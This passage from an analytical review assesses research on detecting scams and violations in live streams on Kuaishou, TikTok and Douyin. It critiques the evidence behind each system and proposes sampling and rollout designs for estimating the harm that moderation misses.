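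If a platform waits for reports, people must see the harmful content before it acts. A scam could reach many viewers before six of them reported it, and a scammer who replaced each video after a few reports would never reach that limit.

Neither the live test nor the benchmark measures the value of KuaiMod's daily updates, because neither compares the updated system with one left unchanged. Lu and colleagues argue that frequent updates matter, citing as evidence that RoBERTa, a much smaller model they trained on Kuaishou's data, outperformed GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was more accurate on the simple task of separating violations from harmless videos (76.2% compared with 74.0%). Even if RoBERTa had clearly won, that would mainly have shown that training on the platform's own labels helps.

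### Matching known violations on TikTok

A platform can also respond to new violations by keeping a searchable collection of examples. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that divides each live stream into 20-second clips. A classifier checks each clip for known types of violation, mainly unauthorised broadcasts of sports, films, television and music, while a matching system compares the clip with past violations.

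Matching takes three steps. An image-based search finds the most similar clips in the collection. A second model compares the images and the speech, because many harmless streams share backgrounds and screen layouts. The system then checks whether several clips from the stream match clips from the same past violation in a consistent order, which makes a chance resemblance less likely.

The matching system increases coverage by about 22%. This seems to mean that it finds another 22 violations for every 100 the classifier catches. Engineers can in principle add a new example to the collection without retraining either model, so this approach could react faster than weekly or even daily training.

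Yew and colleagues tested upgrades to the classifier and the matching system over a few weeks, with 10% of traffic in each group. Adding sound and speech to the classifier, and training it to imitate a larger model, reduced views of violating streams by 1.2% and the time people spent on them by 2.7%. Similar changes to the matching system reduced views of unwanted streams by 0.6% and views of duplicate streams by 2.3%. In a longer comparison, the classifier reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and matching reduced them by a further 2% to 4%.

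The published 95% confidence interval for the 1.2% figure runs from −0.148% to −0.087%, which does not include −1.2%. The middle of the interval is about a tenth of the published effect, so there may be a misplaced decimal point, or the two figures may use different units.

With its threshold set for 80% precision, the classifier catches 67% of violations in the test data but reduces unwanted views by only about 4%. Other moderation may already stop many of the same streams, and people can watch a stream before the system reacts. "Unwanted" may also cover more than the violations the classifier looks for. LPCD's higher scores could likewise mean slightly fewer victims, or far fewer if it catches the scams that attract the most viewers.

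TikTok also uses much stricter thresholds than those that give 90% recall in the Douyin results. The system acts automatically only at thresholds that give 90% precision, where the classifier catches 47% of violations and the model that compares pairs of clips catches 41% of true matches. People review less certain cases, and hosts can appeal.

Yew and colleagues do not explain how they identified the unwanted streams they counted. If they counted only streams that moderators or models eventually found, their count leaves out violations that everyone missed. Better detection could even raise the count by revealing streams that previously went unnoticed.

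The test also provides limited evidence about repackaged scams. Matching works well when someone rebroadcasts a film with a new border or background, because much of the picture and sound stays the same. But a lottery scam and a job-offer scam may share neither images nor words. To match them, a system would have to compare what the participants do rather than how the stream looks.

### Recurring routines on Douyin

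CS-VAR makes that kind of comparison so that a language model can recognise a routine when it is presented with a different story. For each training session, Qiao and colleagues take up to five segments of the host's behaviour and three of viewers', and retrieve one match for each segment from other sessions that CS-VAR's small model classifies as risky.

Unlike TikTok's system, CS-VAR does this only during training. The language model is too slow and expensive for live use, so the small model works alone after training. When moderators discover a new routine, engineers have to add it to the training data, run the language model again and retrain the small model before CS-VAR can use it.

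Retrieval helps modestly offline. On the May in-distribution test, removing it lowered PR-AUC from 0.7721 to 0.7616 and raised the false positive rate at 90% recall from 11.9% to 13.2%. The test sessions come from about ten days after training, so the test does not measure whether retrieval helps more once scammers have changed their stories.

In the December live test, CS-VAR had a PR-AUC of 0.6643, compared with 0.6096 for the Transformer and 0.4543 for XGBoost. At 90% recall, it flagged 12% fewer harmless sessions than the Transformer, a smaller reduction than LPCD's 29% a month later. Qiao and colleagues did not publish a test of CS-VAR and LPCD on the same live traffic. Both live tests used logs with ten harmless sessions for each harmful one, and neither measured effects on users.

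### Measuring the harm that every system misses

Enforcement totals do not show how much harm a platform misses. Qiao and colleagues cite a live-streaming platform that sanctioned more than 50,000 e-commerce hosts between January and August 2025. If that number doubled the following year, the cause could be more fraud, better detection or stricter rules. The total would also count a scammer several times if they returned with a new account after each ban, and it would leave out anyone the platform never caught.

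Independent reviewers can estimate how much harm moderation misses from a random sample, as Singh and colleagues did on Bluesky. Their study assessed Bluesky's existing moderation rather than a causal classifier. None of the live tests of LPCD, CS-VAR, KuaiMod or TikTok's system reports a comparable estimate from a random sample of traffic.

Such estimates take a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. At one scam per thousand sessions, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 sessions to find 100 scams. Checking flagged and unflagged sessions at different rates reduces the work. Suppose a platform has a million sessions, and its classifier flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find 60 scams, which suggests 600 among all the flagged ones. They then check 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions and find 2 scams, which suggests the classifier missed 396. The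 estimated recall is 600/996, or about 60%.

That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two missed scams. Chance variation in that number alone gives a 95% interval for recall from about 30% to 93%. Sampling more of the unflagged sessions with fairly high scores would make the estimate more precise, as long as reviewers also checked some with low scores, because a scam with a completely new story might score low. If a platform only wants to know which of two classifiers catches more scams with the same number of flags, reviewers need to check only the sessions that one classifier flags and the other does not.

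Reviewers may not be able to tell whether a session is a scam by watching it, since the theft happens elsewhere. Payment records, bank complaints or interviews with viewers could reveal the losses. With this data, a platform could also measure harm by money lost instead of by number of sessions, which would give a scam with many victims more weight than one with none.

An A/B test that divides viewers into groups misses much of how scammers respond to a new classifier, because the same host broadcasts to both groups. If the host changes stories because the classifier keeps cutting off part of the audience, both groups see the new story. Assigning hosts rather than viewers to the old or new classifier would avoid this, but a scammer with several accounts could notice which ones survive and copy their methods to the rest. A platform could instead introduce the classifier at different times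 in different regions or types of stream, and track losses and new stories for several months. Scammers might then move to regions or types of stream still using the old classifier, so the platform would have to measure losses there too.
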